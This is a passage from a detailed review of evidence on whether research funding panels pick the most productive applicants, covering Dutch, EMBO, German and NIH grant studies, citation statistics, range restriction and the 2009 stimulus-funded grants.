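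The paper drew a different objection in April 2009, when van den Besselaar announced it on SIGMETRICS, a mailing list for people who study publication and citation data. David Wojick, who had read only the abstract, questioned using past performance as the yardstick. He argued that a council should judge proposals on their merit, more or less independently of the applicant's past work, since a researcher may make one important discovery and never match it, or the field may move on. If proposals should be judged this way, a weak correlation between past record and funding does not count against the council.

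Ronald Rousseau, then president of an international society for the field, disagreed. He thought past performance proves what a person can do, while a proposal alone proves only that they can make credible promises. He made an exception for young scientists, who have not yet had the chance to prove anything. Van den Besselaar pointed out that MaGW itself considers the quality of both the researcher and the proposal.

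Wojick was right that giving past record little weight is not in itself a mistake, but his objection does not apply to referee scores, because referees do assess the proposal. In a second reply, van den Besselaar wrote that he would have expected referee scores to matter most in the open competition and past record to matter most in the career grants. He reported that neither could explain success within the top half in either case. The scheme-by-scheme figures in his own 2007 report do not fully support this, because referee scores still correlated with funding in Vidi and Vici when only the best rejected applicants were kept. In his view, councils claim to select the best applicants but actually remove the weakest, and selecting the best "may be an impossible task anyhow".

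### Applying one rule to both groups

A fairer test applies the same standard to funded and rejected applicants. The simplest is a single citation cutoff, such as the 26 or so citations in the 2007 analysis by van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff. The council funded 96 of the 238 applications from people above that cutoff (40 percent) and 179 of the 948 from people below it (19 percent). Well-cited applicants were about twice as likely to win, though psychology again accounts for part of this difference.

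This cutoff applies equally to both groups, but it does not show whether the council could choose among strong applications. The council's own sorting is more useful for that. The council labeled 568 of the 1,186 applications fundable, roughly the top half, using the same standard for all of them, and had money for 275. The averages below combine the figures that van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff published separately for men and women.

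| Measure | Funded | Fundable but not funded | Not fundable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 275 | 293 | 618 |
| Publications | 4.5 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Citations | 36 | 18 | 15 |
| Referee score (1 is best) | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Among applicants whose proposals were judged fundable, those who won grants had better reviews and twice as many citations as those who did not. They scored higher on all three measures in each of the four schemes, although in Vici only three fundable applications went unfunded. Van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff reported that these differences were statistically significant in the combined data, but their conclusions are based on the trimmed sample.

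These figures do not fit the claim that review can weed out the weakest applicants but cannot rank the strongest. Fundable applicants who missed out had barely more citations than unfundable ones, and in the open competition both groups averaged 20. The citation gap between funded applicants and fundable ones who missed out was larger. Referee scores fit the claim somewhat better. They differed by a full point between the unfundable and the fundable who missed out, and by less than half a point between the fundable who missed out and the funded.

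The differences among fundable applications are averages and would be of limited use for predicting a single decision. When van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff ran a discriminant analysis within each scheme, it could not separate funded applications from fundable ones that were rejected. About a third of the citation gap probably comes from the larger share of psychologists among the winners. The council also decided which applications were fundable, so the comparison shows how its final choices related to these measures, but not whether it was right about which applications were fundable.

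Differences may shrink further among the very best applicants. According to Bornmann and colleagues, Melin and Danell studied the top eight percent of applicants to a Swedish research foundation and found that the winners had been only slightly more or less productive than the rest. But Wang found that among papers rejected by a computer science conference, those with higher average reviewer scores later collected more citations than a random selection, so scores can be somewhat informative even within a group that reviewers have already sorted.

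## Dutch and European applicants three years after the decision

The Dutch figures so far compare the council's choices with what applicants had already published. By 2010, Bornmann and colleagues could examine what some of the same applicants published next. They also included applicants to two programs of the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), which supports life scientists, and analyzed both data sets in the same way. They used only the final decisions, so their results bear on whether committees chose well, not on whether individual referees' scores were informative.

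### The applicants

The Dutch part covers 671 applications from 2003 to 2005, 370 in psychology and 301 in economics. Bornmann and colleagues picked these disciplines because publication and citation counts are more accepted in them than in the other social sciences. The council funded 119 of the psychology applications (32 percent) and 46 of the economics applications (15 percent).

EMBO's Long-Term Fellowship pays for up to two years of postdoctoral research, and 130 of 668 applicants won one in 1998. Its Young Investigator program supports scientists who have recently set up their first independent laboratory, and it accepted 39 of 297 applicants in 2001 and 2002. *Does the Committee Peer Review Select the Best Applicants for Funding?* (Bornmann, Wallon and Ledin, 2008) describes how both programs choose. Fellowship applicants must have a first-author paper, and Young Investigator applicants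 must have a last-author paper from their own laboratory. An EMBO member who knows the field interviews each applicant and reports to the committee. Each committee member then gives a score from 1 to 10, and the committee debates the ranking before it decides.

The table gives the averages for papers published in the three years after the application.

| Group | Citations: funded | All rejected | Best-rejected | Papers: funded | All rejected | Best-rejected |
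|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch psychology | 60–65 | 42 | 71 | 6.3–6.8 | 5.9 | 8.2 |
| Dutch economics | 13 | 11 | 20 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| EMBO fellowships | 171 | 112 | 179 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| EMBO Young Investigators | 197 | 114 | 161 | 10.3 | 7.3 | 6.6 |

Funded applicants did better than rejected applicants as a whole on both measures in all four groups. The differences were statistically significant in the two EMBO programs but in neither Dutch discipline. The test compares ranks, so a gap as large as the psychologists' can be statistically insignificant if a few heavily cited people account for most of it.

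The Dutch averages are less reliable than the EMBO ones. Bornmann and colleagues give two different averages for the same funded psychologists, so the table shows a range. The paper totals they list also imply higher averages than the ones they report, about 10.5 papers per funded psychologist and 11.3 per best-rejected psychologist. The order of the groups is the same whichever averages are used.

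### Committees against a citation ranking

To form the best-rejected groups, Bornmann and colleagues ranked the rejected applicants by the average number of citations to papers they had published before applying. Comparing these groups with the winners on those same papers favors the rejected, as in the earlier Dutch study. Comparing later papers is fairer, because nobody used them to select either group. It tests two ways of choosing people against each other. For the fellowships, the committee picked 130 of the 668 applicants, and the researchers then used the citation ranking to pick 130 of the 538 it had turned down.

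The comparison favored the committee in some ways and the citation ranking in another. The committee had first choice of the applicants, and those it chose received the money, which may have raised their output. The citation ranking had the benefit of hindsight. The papers it used came out before the application, but Bornmann and colleagues counted citations to them until early 2006 for the fellowships, about seven years after the decision. A 1997 paper that became highly cited in 2003 could therefore have put its author among the best rejected applicants. No committee in 1998 could have made that ranking, so it isn't much of a failure that the committee did slightly worse.

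The fellowship committee's picks averaged 171 total later citations, nearly the same as the 179 for the ranking's picks. The other 408 rejected applicants averaged only about 91, so both methods found people who did much better than the rest. The Young Investigator committee's picks averaged 197 later citations, compared with 161 for the best-rejected applicants, even though the latter had led on citations to earlier papers by 633 to 358. In both disciplines at the Dutch council, the council's picks had fewer later citations than the ranking's. None of the four differences in later citations between the committees' picks and the ranking's was statistically significant.

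EMBO's winners also published more papers than the best-rejected applicants, while the Dutch winners published fewer. Bornmann and colleagues suggest that papers in indexed journals count for more in EMBO's decisions than in the Dutch council's. The difference may also come partly from their choosing the best-rejected group by citations per paper, which does not favor people who publish a lot. The best-rejected Young Investigator applicants had published slightly fewer papers before applying than rejected applicants in general (6.6 compared with 7.1), so there was little reason to expect them to publish unusually many afterward.

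### Citations per paper

To adjust for the papers' length and number of authors, Bornmann and colleagues used negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary a great deal from case to case. The regression estimates a coefficient b for being funded, and the percentage difference in expected citations per paper is

$$100 \times (e^{b} - 1)$$

For later papers in psychology, b was 0.275. Since e^0.275 is 1.32, papers by funded psychologists received 32 percent more citations than papers by rejected psychologists. The ranges in the table are 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated here from the published coefficients and test statistics.

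| Group | Funded compared with all rejected | Funded compared with best-rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch psychology | +32% (+8 to +60) | +7% (−12 to +30) |
| Dutch economics | +2% (−29 to +47) | −29% (−54 to +12) |
| EMBO fellowships | +21% (+1 to +45) | −17% (−32 to +3) |
| EMBO Young Investigators | +34% (+8 to +67) | −15% (−35 to +12) |

Funded applicants did significantly better than all rejected applicants in every group except economics. Compared with the best-rejected applicants, they did worse in three groups and better in one, but none of these differences is significant. The average of the four differences, weighted toward the more precise estimates, is about −9 percent, with a range from −19 to +3. The citation ranking may therefore have been somewhat better than the committees, or equally good, at identifying people whose later papers would be well cited, and the committees are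 unlikely to have been much better.

Bornmann and colleagues state in their abstract that the most eminent rejected applicants "score better than the awardees on citation impact", but do not mention there that the lead was significant only for papers published before the decision. They conclude that the decisions have no predictive validity when awardees are compared with the best-rejected on citation impact. They acknowledge in the text that some of the differences were not significant, and they count four significant results among the eight regressions that used the best-rejected. Their tables show three, all for earlier papers, which they had used to choose the best-rejected.

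The regressions were also meant to adjust for how long each paper had been available to cite. The published coefficients make sense only if the analysts entered the calendar year, such as 2005, instead of the number of years since publication. If so, the adjustment had almost no effect. The error probably didn't bias the results much, because the papers compared came from the same few years.

The 2008 EMBO study followed the same applicants for longer, until early 2006 for the fellowships and early 2007 for the Young Investigators. Bornmann and colleagues compared funded applicants with all rejected applicants, not just the best of them. In both programs, funded applicants published 31 percent more papers. Each of their later papers drew 22 percent more citations in the fellowship program and 49 percent more in the Young Investigator program, but these citation estimates are very uncertain,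 with ranges of 1 to 46 percent and 17 to 89 percent. EMBO's own report on peer review cites a 2017 analysis of its postdoctoral fellows, in which Klaus and Del Álamo found that the winners did not always outperform other applicants with strong applications.

### Two kinds of error

Averages do not show how many individual decisions turned out badly. Both EMBO papers count two kinds of error using the h-index, which combines the number of papers with their citations. The first is funding an applicant whose h-index is no higher than the median for rejected applicants, and the second is rejecting an applicant whose h-index is at least the median for funded applicants. Bornmann and colleagues stress that "error" here is a statistical term for a decision that does not match the publication data.

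A lottery would produce error rates somewhat above 50 percent, not 100 percent, so these rates are easy to misread. If a committee drew lots, the funded and rejected groups would have about the same median, and about half the people in each group would count as errors. Ties would raise the rate further, because they count as errors in both directions. For example, if 40 percent of applicants had an h-index below 3, 20 percent had exactly 3 and 40 percent had more, a lottery would produce 60 percent errors of each kind. Ties must have been common, especially in economics, where the average later h-index was between 1 and 2.

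| Group and follow-up | Errors among the funded | Errors among the rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch psychology, three years | 53% | 52% |
| Dutch economics, three years | 63% | 56% |
| EMBO fellowships, three years | 56% | 52% |
| EMBO fellowships, about seven years | 37% | 48% |
| EMBO Young Investigators, three years | 36% | 26% |
| EMBO Young Investigators, about five years | 26% | 32% |

Over three years, the Dutch and EMBO fellowship decisions look much like a lottery on this measure, while the Young Investigator decisions were clearly better. In the simple model used earlier for the Dutch data, if a fifth of applicants win, a correlation of 0.2 between the committee's judgment and later performance produces an error rate of about 36 percent for each kind of error, and a correlation of 0.4 produces about 23 percent. The Young Investigator rates mostly fall within that range, so even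 the most successful of these committees probably made judgments that correlated only modestly with later performance.

The fellowship committee's error rate among the people it funded fell from 56 to 37 percent when the same decisions were assessed after about seven years instead of three. Three years after applying for a two-year fellowship, many applicants had only a few papers, and their h-indexes barely differed.

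The 2008 study also reports errors as a share of all fellowship applicants. Seven percent won funding and then did no better than the median rejected applicant. The committee funded only 19 percent of applicants, so this share would have been low even under a lottery, at about 10 percent. Another 39 percent were rejected and then did at least as well as the median winner, compared with about 40 percent under a lottery.

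Bornmann and colleagues attribute the lower error rates among Young Investigators to their longer publication records, which give a committee more to judge. This is plausible, but the program had only 39 winners. Ten of them (26 percent) count as errors over the longer period, and chance could easily explain the difference from the fellowships' 37 percent. The difference among rejected applicants, 32 percent compared with 48, is too large for chance to explain easily.

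### Fellowships in Germany and Sweden

*Selection of research fellowship recipients by committee peer review* (Bornmann and Daniel, 2005) examined 2,697 applications to the Boehringer Ingelheim Fonds, a German foundation that supports young biomedical researchers. It concluded from 2,039 articles by 120 former fellows that the foundation's decisions had high predictive validity. In 21 of 30 comparisons, the fellows' papers were cited more than one and a half times as often as the average paper in related fields. The foundation had written to 433 former fellows, and the 120 were those who replied, had stayed in academic research throughout and supplied complete data. The comparison included no rejected applicants.

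*Selecting scientific excellence through committee peer review* (Bornmann and Daniel, 2006), a later paper on the same foundation, compared 64 successful postdoctoral applicants with 333 rejected ones. Papers by the successful applicants drew 49 percent more citations, or 37 percent more when only first-author papers were counted. But the rejected applicants' papers also drew considerably more citations than the average paper in their fields, so being cited more than the field average does not show that the board picked the better applicants. All the applicants' papers dated from before the decision, so this study tested convergent validity. Neither this study nor the earlier one compared what funded and rejected applicants did afterward.

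Melin and Danell's *The top eight percent* (2006) studied the 40 researchers who reached the final round for a prestigious Swedish grant, half of whom won. Bornmann and colleagues cite only its finding that winners and unsuccessful finalists had similar records beforehand. The study also found that the winners had been more successful in many ways a few years later. The committee may have seen something that the publication lists did not show, or the grant itself may have made the difference. With 20 people in each group, chance could also explain much of either result.

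The German Research Foundation (DFG) runs the Emmy Noether program, which usually funds young scientists for five years to lead their own research group. It funded 52 percent of applicants in the period studied, so relatively few strong applicants were rejected only because money was short. Böhmer, Hornbostel and Meuser evaluated the program for the research institute iFQ in *Postdocs in Deutschland* (2008). They found no significant difference in the number of papers that funded and rejected applicants published, either before or after the decision, and citations hardly differed either. They conclude that it asks too much of reviewers to identify which of so many good researchers will later be the best.

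Funded and rejected applicants differed far more in their careers than in their publications. At least three years after the decision, 48 percent of 79 funded applicants had a permanent professorship, compared with 10 percent of 82 rejected ones. These figures come from a survey answered by 76 percent of funded applicants but only 56 percent of rejected ones. The DFG's *Staying in Research* (2023), which does not depend on survey replies, found that among people who applied between 2007 and 2011, 73 percent of the 311 successful applicants held the title of professor by 2022, compared with 38 percent of the 593 rejected ones. According to an earlier DFG check, its records miss about a fifth of rejected applicants' titles, but correcting for this would raise the share of rejected applicants with the title only to about 47 percent.

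These figures are weak evidence that the reviewers chose well. The program exists to qualify people for professorships, and hiring universities can see who won the award. If winners and losers published equally good work, the award itself may have helped winners get jobs, even if they were no better as researchers.

### What else committees consider

Bornmann and colleagues qualify their results by saying that committees weigh several criteria besides track record, including the proposal, its relevance to society and equal opportunity. They had no measure of the proposals' quality and call this a limitation. The German evaluation supports their description, finding that Emmy Noether reviewers gave great weight to the project idea, the feasibility of the plan, the applicant's independence from a former mentor and where the work would be done.

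This reply is less convincing for later performance than for past record. Social relevance and equal opportunity may not affect citations, but a better scientific idea should sometimes lead to better-cited papers. If committees could recognize such ideas, the applicants they funded should improve relative to the best rejected applicants after the decision.

The funded applicants gained on the best-rejected in all four groups. Their papers from before the decision had drawn 6, 37, 29 and 49 percent fewer citations than those of the best-rejected, in the order of the tables above. Their later papers drew 7 percent more in the first group and 29, 17 and 15 percent fewer in the others. But some of the best-rejected had probably qualified through one unusually successful paper and were unlikely to repeat it, so their lead would have shrunk even if the committees had no ability to recognize promise.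 The funded applicants also had the grant money, and these data cannot separate its effect from that of the committees' judgment.

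## The US National Institutes of Health: one set of grants, two conclusions

The Dutch and EMBO studies compared people who won grants with people who did not. Research on NIH grants usually compares the winners with one another, to see whether projects with better panel scores produced more. Everyone in such data had a grant, so getting one cannot explain differences in output, but the applications that panels liked least are missing. Two teams analyzed the same NIH records within a year of each other. One concluded that panels know something about a project that the applicant's CV does not show, and the other that panel scores are a poor guide to which good applications will be productive. Their figures are mostly compatible. The teams analyzed different subsets of the grants, and one looked at averages while the other looked at how well a score predicts a single grant's results.

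### Six models and 137,215 grants

Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, studied 137,215 R01 grants that NIH funded from 1980 through 2008. For each grant they counted the publications that acknowledged it within five years, the citations those publications had received by 2013, and related patents. They left out rejected applications so that the effect of funding itself would not be mistaken for good selection.

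The average percentile score in the sample was 14.2, where lower is better, with a standard deviation of 10.2 points. Only about 1 percent of the grants scored worse than 50. Citations varied far more. The median grant had 116, but the mean was 291 and the standard deviation 574, because a small number of grants had far more citations than the rest.

Li and Agha used Poisson regression, a method for counts in which each extra point on the score changes the expected outcome by a fixed percentage. If b is the coefficient on the score, the difference that goes with a score one standard deviation worse is

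$$100 \times (e^{10.17\,b} - 1)$$

For publications, b was −0.0155 before any adjustments, which gives 14.6 percent fewer publications. The figure for citations was 18.6 percent fewer.

A panel could produce results like these by scoring the applicant's CV or the university's reputation instead of the proposal, so Li and Agha added controls cumulatively from one model to the next.

| Model | Controls added | Fewer publications | Fewer citations |
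|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 14.6% | 18.6% |
| 2 | Panel, year and NIH institute | 8.8% | 19.6% |
| 3 | Applicant's earlier publications and citations | 7.4% | 15.2% |
| 4 | Degrees and years since the last one | Little change | Little change |
| 5 | Earlier NIH grants | Little change | Little change |
| 6 | Institution's rank, gender and ethnicity | 7.3% | 14.8% |

Model 2 compares only grants that the same panel reviewed in the same year. This accounts for differences between fields and for the extra time older grants had to collect citations. Model 3 adds the applicant's papers from the previous five years, including how many were among the most cited. It counts only the citations those papers had received by the time of the review, whereas the citation rankings in the Dutch and EMBO studies also included later citations.

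The publication record accounted for less than a quarter of the link between scores and later citations, and the remaining controls made hardly any difference. Among applicants with similar publication records, training, grant histories and institutions who were reviewed by the same panel in the same year, a score ten points worse was associated with about 15 percent fewer citations on average. Li and Agha attribute this difference to what the panels learned from reading the proposals. In The Scientist's *Study: Peer Review Predicts Success*, Pierre Azoulay, an MIT economist who was not involved, took the result to mean that NIH "is doing a pretty good job".

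Other factors may explain at least part of the remaining link. Li and Agha matched papers to people by last name and initials, so their controls measure each applicant's record with some error, and reviewers may have responded to parts of the record that the controls missed. Applications can also describe work that is nearly done. *Project Selection in NIH* (Park, Lee and Kim, 2014) repeats a common complaint that the system encourages this. A panel can easily predict a publication when the preliminary results already contain most of the paper. This may matter particularly for renewals, which made up 44 percent of the sample.

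The six models also leave out the size of the grant, although NIH cut budgets more for worse-scored applications.

### The best scores and the worst

The link was strongest for the most-cited papers. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 22 percent fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1 percent, 19 percent fewer in the top 1 percent and 16 percent fewer in the top 5 percent. It was also associated with 14 percent fewer patents.

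Most of this association came from the best scores. Grants scored near 0 produced about 0.05 more papers in the top 0.1 percent than grants scored near 10. Such papers are so rare that this difference amounts to doubling the average number. Between scores of 20 and 30, the difference was only 0.0004.

Van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff had suggested that the Dutch council could remove weak applications but could not pick the best. Li and Agha found nearly the reverse. After adjusting for applicants' records, they saw no sign that grants with better scores produced fewer rarely cited papers. However, NIH panels had already rejected most of the applications they considered weak, so data on funded grants can't show whether those rejections were right. Li and Agha think it unlikely that NIH systematically rejects high-potential work, because better scores went with better results among funded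 grants. This extrapolates from funded grants to rejected applications, and studies of people who narrowly missed a grant are better evidence.

For grants with scores worse than 50, the relationship reversed, and worse scores went with more citations. There were only about 1,400 such grants. An application with a score of 60 would normally have had no chance, so someone at the institute must have seen a special reason to fund it. Li and Agha conclude that program officers, the NIH staff who recommend awards, were finding the few applications that were better than their scores. This suggests the staff chose well, but it doesn't mean the average application with a score of 60 is better than the average one with a score of 50.

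### The same grants without the poor scores

In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016), Fang, Bowen and Casadevall objected that Li and Agha's sample included many grants whose scores would no longer be competitive. Paylines rarely exceeded the 20th percentile, and at some institutes they had been around the 10th. Fang and colleagues obtained the data from Li and from Richard Nakamura of NIH, and kept the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better.

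Within this group, each additional point on the score went with 9.6 fewer citations and 0.13 fewer publications. The r² for citations was 0.0078 (a correlation of about 0.09), so a linear fit to the scores accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in citations. Fang and colleagues calculated an AUC of 0.54 for separating productive grants from unproductive ones, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Even among the 1,987 grants whose scores rounded to zero, the best possible, 17 percent produced no citations.

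They also imagined an agency that could afford only half of these grants and chose strictly by score. They estimated a 58 percent chance that it would fund a grant from the better-cited half, compared with 50 percent under a lottery. Their AUC implies a chance closer to 53 percent. The higher figure probably comes from the many tied scores around the midpoint.

Fang and colleagues found that grants with scores of 2 or better received significantly more citations than the others, but that among grants scored from 3 to 20, better scores brought no such advantage. They concluded that reviewers can recognize extremely strong applications but have little ability to rank the rest of the good ones. The half of grants with more publications had an average score of 9.2, only slightly better than the other half's 9.9.

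Some of their evidence for the flat stretch is weaker than it looks. They report that grants one point apart did not differ significantly in publications. But the overall trend predicts a gap of only 0.13 publications between neighboring scores, and with about 5,000 grants at each score, publication counts vary so much that chance alone would often produce a gap of 0.2. Comparisons between neighboring scores would therefore usually find no significant difference at any step, even if grants scored 5 were clearly more productive than grants scored 18.

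### Large differences in averages, poor predictions

A drop of 9.6 citations per point adds up to 96 over ten points, a large difference that equals about a third of the average grant's 291 citations. But citations to grants with the same score have a standard deviation of about 600, so an individual grant can easily end up far from the average for its score. The same slope can therefore look important to an agency that funds thousands of projects but almost useless to someone who wants to predict how one project will turn out.

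Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers might only identify the top 20 percent of applications, and that NIH could then choose among them at random or according to its program priorities. If an agency could fund half of that group, choosing by score instead of by lot would improve the average score by about five points. At 9.6 citations per point, the agency would gain roughly 48 citations per grant, about a sixth of the average, which is a larger difference than most readers would infer from an AUC of 0.54.

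The true gain from using scores is probably smaller than a sixth, because some of the slope has nothing to do with reviewers' judgment. Fang and colleagues point out that citations per paper about doubled between 1980 and 2004 while paylines became stricter, so newer grants would have had both better scores and more citations. Li and Agha compared grants within the same panel and year, which removes this effect. The link between scores and citations remained, but the link with publications shrank by about 40 percent. Fang and colleagues also note that NIH tended to fund exceptions beyond the payline late in the year, often with smaller budgets, which could have reduced their output.

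Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, suggest that the advantage at the very top could also come from the Matthew effect, in which success brings researchers more success than their work alone would earn. Reviewers might agree on a famous applicant, whose papers then attract citations partly because of the name. Li and Agha's controls for past papers, grants and institution should remove much of this effect, though no controls capture fame completely.

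### The heart institute and a smaller biomedical program

The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) had already produced less encouraging results. Danthi, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Percentile ranking and citation impact of a large cohort*, followed 1,492 cardiovascular R01 grants funded from 2001 to 2008 and found no association between percentile scores and publications or citations per million dollars. The study used raw citation counts. In a follow-up, *Prior publication productivity, grant percentile ranking, and topic-normalized citation impact*, Kaltman, Evans and colleagues (2014) acknowledged that the earlier study had not adjusted for field, article type or year, or considered the applicants' previous productivity.

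Lauer and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment*, then extended the data to 6,873 new grants from 1980 to 2011. These grants produced 62,468 articles, 22 percent of which were among the most-cited tenth for their topic, type and year. Better-scored grants produced slightly more of these highly cited articles (this is the AUC of 0.52 mentioned earlier). They also had larger budgets, and the association between scores and highly cited articles disappeared when Lauer and colleagues counted those articles per million dollars.

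One interpretation is that the projects panels favored produced more because they had more money, not because they were better. But dividing output by dollars is fair only if twice the money normally buys twice the output. If larger grants yield less per dollar, the calculation makes well-scored grants look less productive because they are large. It could also do this to expensive kinds of research, such as work with patients.

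*The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures* (Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues, 2014) provides some evidence against a simple link between money and output. It studied the anonymous biomedical program whose 227 awards were discussed earlier. The American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS) reviewed 2,063 applications for the program between 1999 and 2006. Larger awards did not receive significantly more citations, and budgets were almost unrelated to scores. Better scores still went with more citations, and larger budgets are unlikely to explain why in this program.

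Gallo and colleagues report an R² of 0.44 between scores and citations, far higher than anything from NIH, but it describes averages rather than individual grants. They grouped grants that had the same score, averaged the citations in each of the 21 groups, and fitted a line to those averages. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual grants that makes prediction hard. They also compared the individual grants scored 1.7 or better with the rest, and the test statistic from that comparison corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.18. At that correlation, scores would account for about 3 percent of the variation in citations.

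Even 3 percent may be somewhat too high. Average scores and average age-adjusted citations both improved over the eight years, so part of the link could reflect differences between years rather than between projects. On the other hand, Gallo and colleagues excluded one extraordinarily successful grant with an excellent score of 1.3, and including it would have made the reviewers look better.

They offer several reasons their reviewers might have done better than NIH's. The program assembled new panels to suit each year's applications, and it funded some projects with scores that NIH would probably have turned down. It also treated every application as new, whereas NIH applicants could revise and resubmit. A revised application may score well because the applicant followed the reviewers' suggestions, which could hide what reviewers first thought of the idea. The study can't show which of these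 reasons matters, if any.

### How much the missing applications matter

A correlation among applications in the top fifth shows only how well panels rank applications near the payline, not whether they can tell good applications from bad ones. Lindner and Nakamura illustrate the difference with a test that the psychologist Robert Thorndike developed for choosing trainee pilots. Test scores had a correlation of 0.64 with completing the training, but only 0.18 among the 13 percent of candidates with the best scores. An air force that had trained only those candidates might have concluded that the test was nearly useless, even though it was very good at identifying people who would fail.

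A standard formula estimates what the correlation would be if the scores covered their full range. Let r be the correlation in the narrow band, and let k be how many times wider the spread of scores is in the full group:

$$R = \frac{k\,r}{\sqrt{1 + r^2(k^2 - 1)}}$$

If scores are evenly spread, the standard deviation over 0 to 100 is five times the standard deviation over 0 to 20, so k is 5. Fang and colleagues' figure of 0.0078 for r² gives an r of 0.088, and

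$$R = \frac{5 \times 0.088}{\sqrt{1 + 0.0078 \times 24}} \approx 0.4$$

With a correlation of 0.4, panels would be quite useful for sorting the full range of applications, even though they could barely rank the best ones. A correlation of about that strength would also explain the better error rates in EMBO's Young Investigator program.

But the formula requires citations to keep falling by the same amount for every extra point, which is impossible. The average grant in Li and Agha's sample had a score of about 14 and 291 citations. If citations fell by 9.6 for each further point, they would reach zero at about the 45th percentile and be negative for every application beyond it. Li and Agha also found that the slope was steepest among the best scores, so extending a straight line from the top fifth is unreliable.

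The formula also assumes that citations vary equally at every score, but Gallo and colleagues found that they varied much more among well-scored grants. Less variation among poorly scored projects would make the overall correlation higher than the formula gives, which partly offsets the effect of a flattening slope.

If average citations instead fall by about 3 percent per point, and the standard deviation is always about twice the average, as it was in Li and Agha's data, the correlation for scores from 0 to 20 is also about 0.09. The correlation for all applications depends on how citations vary with scores above 20.

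| What happens beyond a score of 20 | Correlation, 0 to 20 | Correlation, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Citations fall in a straight line, constant variation | 0.09 | 0.4 |
| Citations keep falling by 3% per point | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| Citations stop falling | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The last possibility is probably too pessimistic, because Li and Agha found that citations kept declining until a score of about 50. The overall correlation is therefore probably between 0.06 and 0.3, and it could be toward the upper end. Fang and colleagues' data are compatible both with panels that are fairly good at sorting applications and with panels that are hardly better than chance, because the overall correlation depends on projects that NIH never funded.

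Panels usually don't discuss applications in the bottom half, so these applications never receive a percentile score. Anyone calculating an "overall" correlation has to assume an order for them.

### Exceptions and rewritten projects

Lindner and Nakamura argue that studies of funded grants, including those that find scores informative, are not valid tests of NIH peer review. Nakamura had helped Li and Agha with their data and later supplied the data to Fang and colleagues.

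Besides range restriction, Lindner and Nakamura argue that the few applications funded despite poor scores were not typical of applications with such scores. In the grants they examined, from 2007 and 2008, 97 percent of awards had scores of 30 or better. Between the 30th and 35th percentiles, institutes funded only one application in 16, and Lindner and Nakamura write that staff "cherry-pick" those that stand out. If staff choose well, the funded grants with poor scores will do better than most applications with those scores would have done, making the scores look less informative than they are. The reversal that Li and Agha found beyond 50 is an extreme example.

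Lindner and Nakamura's remaining objection about the projects is that NIH doesn't always fund them as the panel reviewed them. After the review, an institute can ask an applicant to correct a weakness in the design, supply missing information or drop an unnecessary experiment. The score stays the same even if the project improves. Projects with worse scores received larger cuts and waited longer for an award, which Lindner and Nakamura take as evidence of more extensive negotiation. A reviewer might have correctly identified a flaw in a proposal, and the project might then have succeeded because the institute made the applicant fix it.

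That would also make scores look less informative than they were. The cuts could have the opposite effect, because a project with less money and time will usually produce fewer papers. Lindner and Nakamura don't estimate the size of either effect. Their objections give good reason to think the NIH studies could understate what panels know, but they don't show that panels know much more.

They say a proper test would require an agency to fund projects chosen at random from the whole range of scores, have them carried out as submitted, and judge the results by a better measure than citations. The agency would have to spend public money on projects that reviewers had advised against and deliberately leave known flaws uncorrected. A more realistic version might fund a small random sample of applications with middling scores. NIH has come closest to such a test unintentionally, as a result of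 economic policy.

### Grants that the 2009 stimulus rescued

In February 2009, Congress passed the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, an economic stimulus law that gave NIH an extra $10.4 billion to spend within two years. NIH used some of it to fund applications that panels had reviewed favorably but that had missed the payline. NIH counted 3,869 such awards in the 2009 fiscal year, worth $1.41 billion. The heart institute (NHLBI) planned to consider ordinary R01 applications from the 15.1 through the 25th percentile, with the limit set at the 35th percentile for early-stage investigators.

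The stimulus funding produced results from projects that NIH would otherwise have rejected, and such results are normally missing. Park and colleagues compared these projects with those funded from the regular budget. Publications from the stimulus projects had 13.8 percent less citation impact per dollar and were 2.2 percentage points less likely to be among the most-cited 5 percent. The two groups were equally likely to produce no publications at all. Among R01 grants alone, the stimulus projects also produced 19 percent fewer publications per dollar.

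The applications above the payline were therefore better on average than those just below it, even though NIH considered both worth funding. The size of the difference is consistent with Li and Agha's estimate for a gap of about ten points. Because Park and colleagues adjusted for the amount of funding, larger budgets are less likely to explain the difference here than in the heart institute's data.

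The comparison is still weak evidence about ranking near the payline. The regular group included the applications with the best scores, and these could account for the entire difference. The comparison therefore wouldn't help a program officer choose between a score of 14 and a score of 16. The stimulus projects were also not a random sample. The heart institute, for example, wanted applications that could make significant advances with a two-year grant, which would have favored quick projects over ambitious ones.

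Park and colleagues also found that the difference almost disappeared once they adjusted for observable features of the projects and teams. Team size, recent grant money and the institution's record of winning grants all predicted citation impact, and these features alone might have separated the two groups about as well as NIH did. This is harder to reconcile with Li and Agha's conclusion that panels add a good deal to what a CV shows. The studies don't necessarily conflict, because Li and Agha compared scores among grants, while Park and colleagues compared groups on either side of a cutoff, which is a much cruder use of the panels' judgment.

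### How NIH uses scores in 2026

Before NIH changed its policy in January 2026, about half of its institutes set paylines, according to its announcement of the new strategy. Now that none of them may do so, no score even roughly guarantees funding. NIH denies that this makes reviewers less important. According to its summary of a webinar on the strategy, Jon Lorsch, the deputy director for extramural research, which covers grants to outside scientists, said of peer review that the new approach "increases its importance and the value of the input it provides".

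The overall success rate for NIH applications has also fallen, from about 20 percent to about 13 percent in the 2025 fiscal year, according to *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* (DrugMonkey, 2026), a blog post by a pseudonymous NIH reviewer. One reason is that NIH now commits money for several years of a project at once. NIH used to fund virtually every application that scored at about the 9th percentile or better, but in 2025 it did so only up to the 4th percentile, and many applications with single-digit scores were not funded.

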